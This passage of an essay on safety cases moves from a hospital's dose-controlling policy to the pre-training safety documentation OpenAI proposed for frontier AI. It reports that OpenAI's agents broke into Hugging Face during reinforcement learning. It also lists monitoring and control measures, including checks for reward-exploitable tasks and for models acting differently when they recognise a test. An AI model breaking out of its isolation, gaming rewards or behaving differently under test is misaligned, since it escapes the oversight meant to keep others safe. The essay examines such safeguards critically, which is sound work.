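Suppose the versions differ in 1% of stays and the plan permits an increase of 10<sup>-5</sup>. Then at most one in 1,000 of the differing stays may end in a serious failure. Showing this takes about 3,000 differing stays under the new version, which would take the hospital 30 years at 100 a year. It would have to rely on the simulator again, with its factor of ten. A plan is therefore much easier to justify for changes that can only make the system more cautious, such as a lower maximum rate of dose increase, provided that undertreatment isn't also a hazard, as it is for a drug that supports blood pressure.

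### Safety cases before training

The safety case for a dosing policy that learns in a simulator can wait until the policy is released. The largest general-purpose AI models need one sooner, because companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, during which they can act on real computers. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was holding back its largest planned run.

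On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

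The journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover training methods that discourage harmful behaviour, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring. Engineers must look for flawed tasks that a model could exploit for reward, and check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company has to activate a plan for pausing the affected runs. OpenAI was still introducing these rules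 internally when it announced them.

The automatic pause and the dissent report would be good additions to a hospital's safety case. A stopping rule works better if nobody needs courage to apply it, and a named critic is more likely to ask whether the shield and the simulator share a model. But these procedural rules don't set a tolerable failure rate or a confidence level, so they cannot yet support a claim like the illustrative requirement. In addition, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas an aviation authority is an outside body that can refuse approval.

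A dissent report is useful only insofar as its author is free to write it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to an Associated Press report that month, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.
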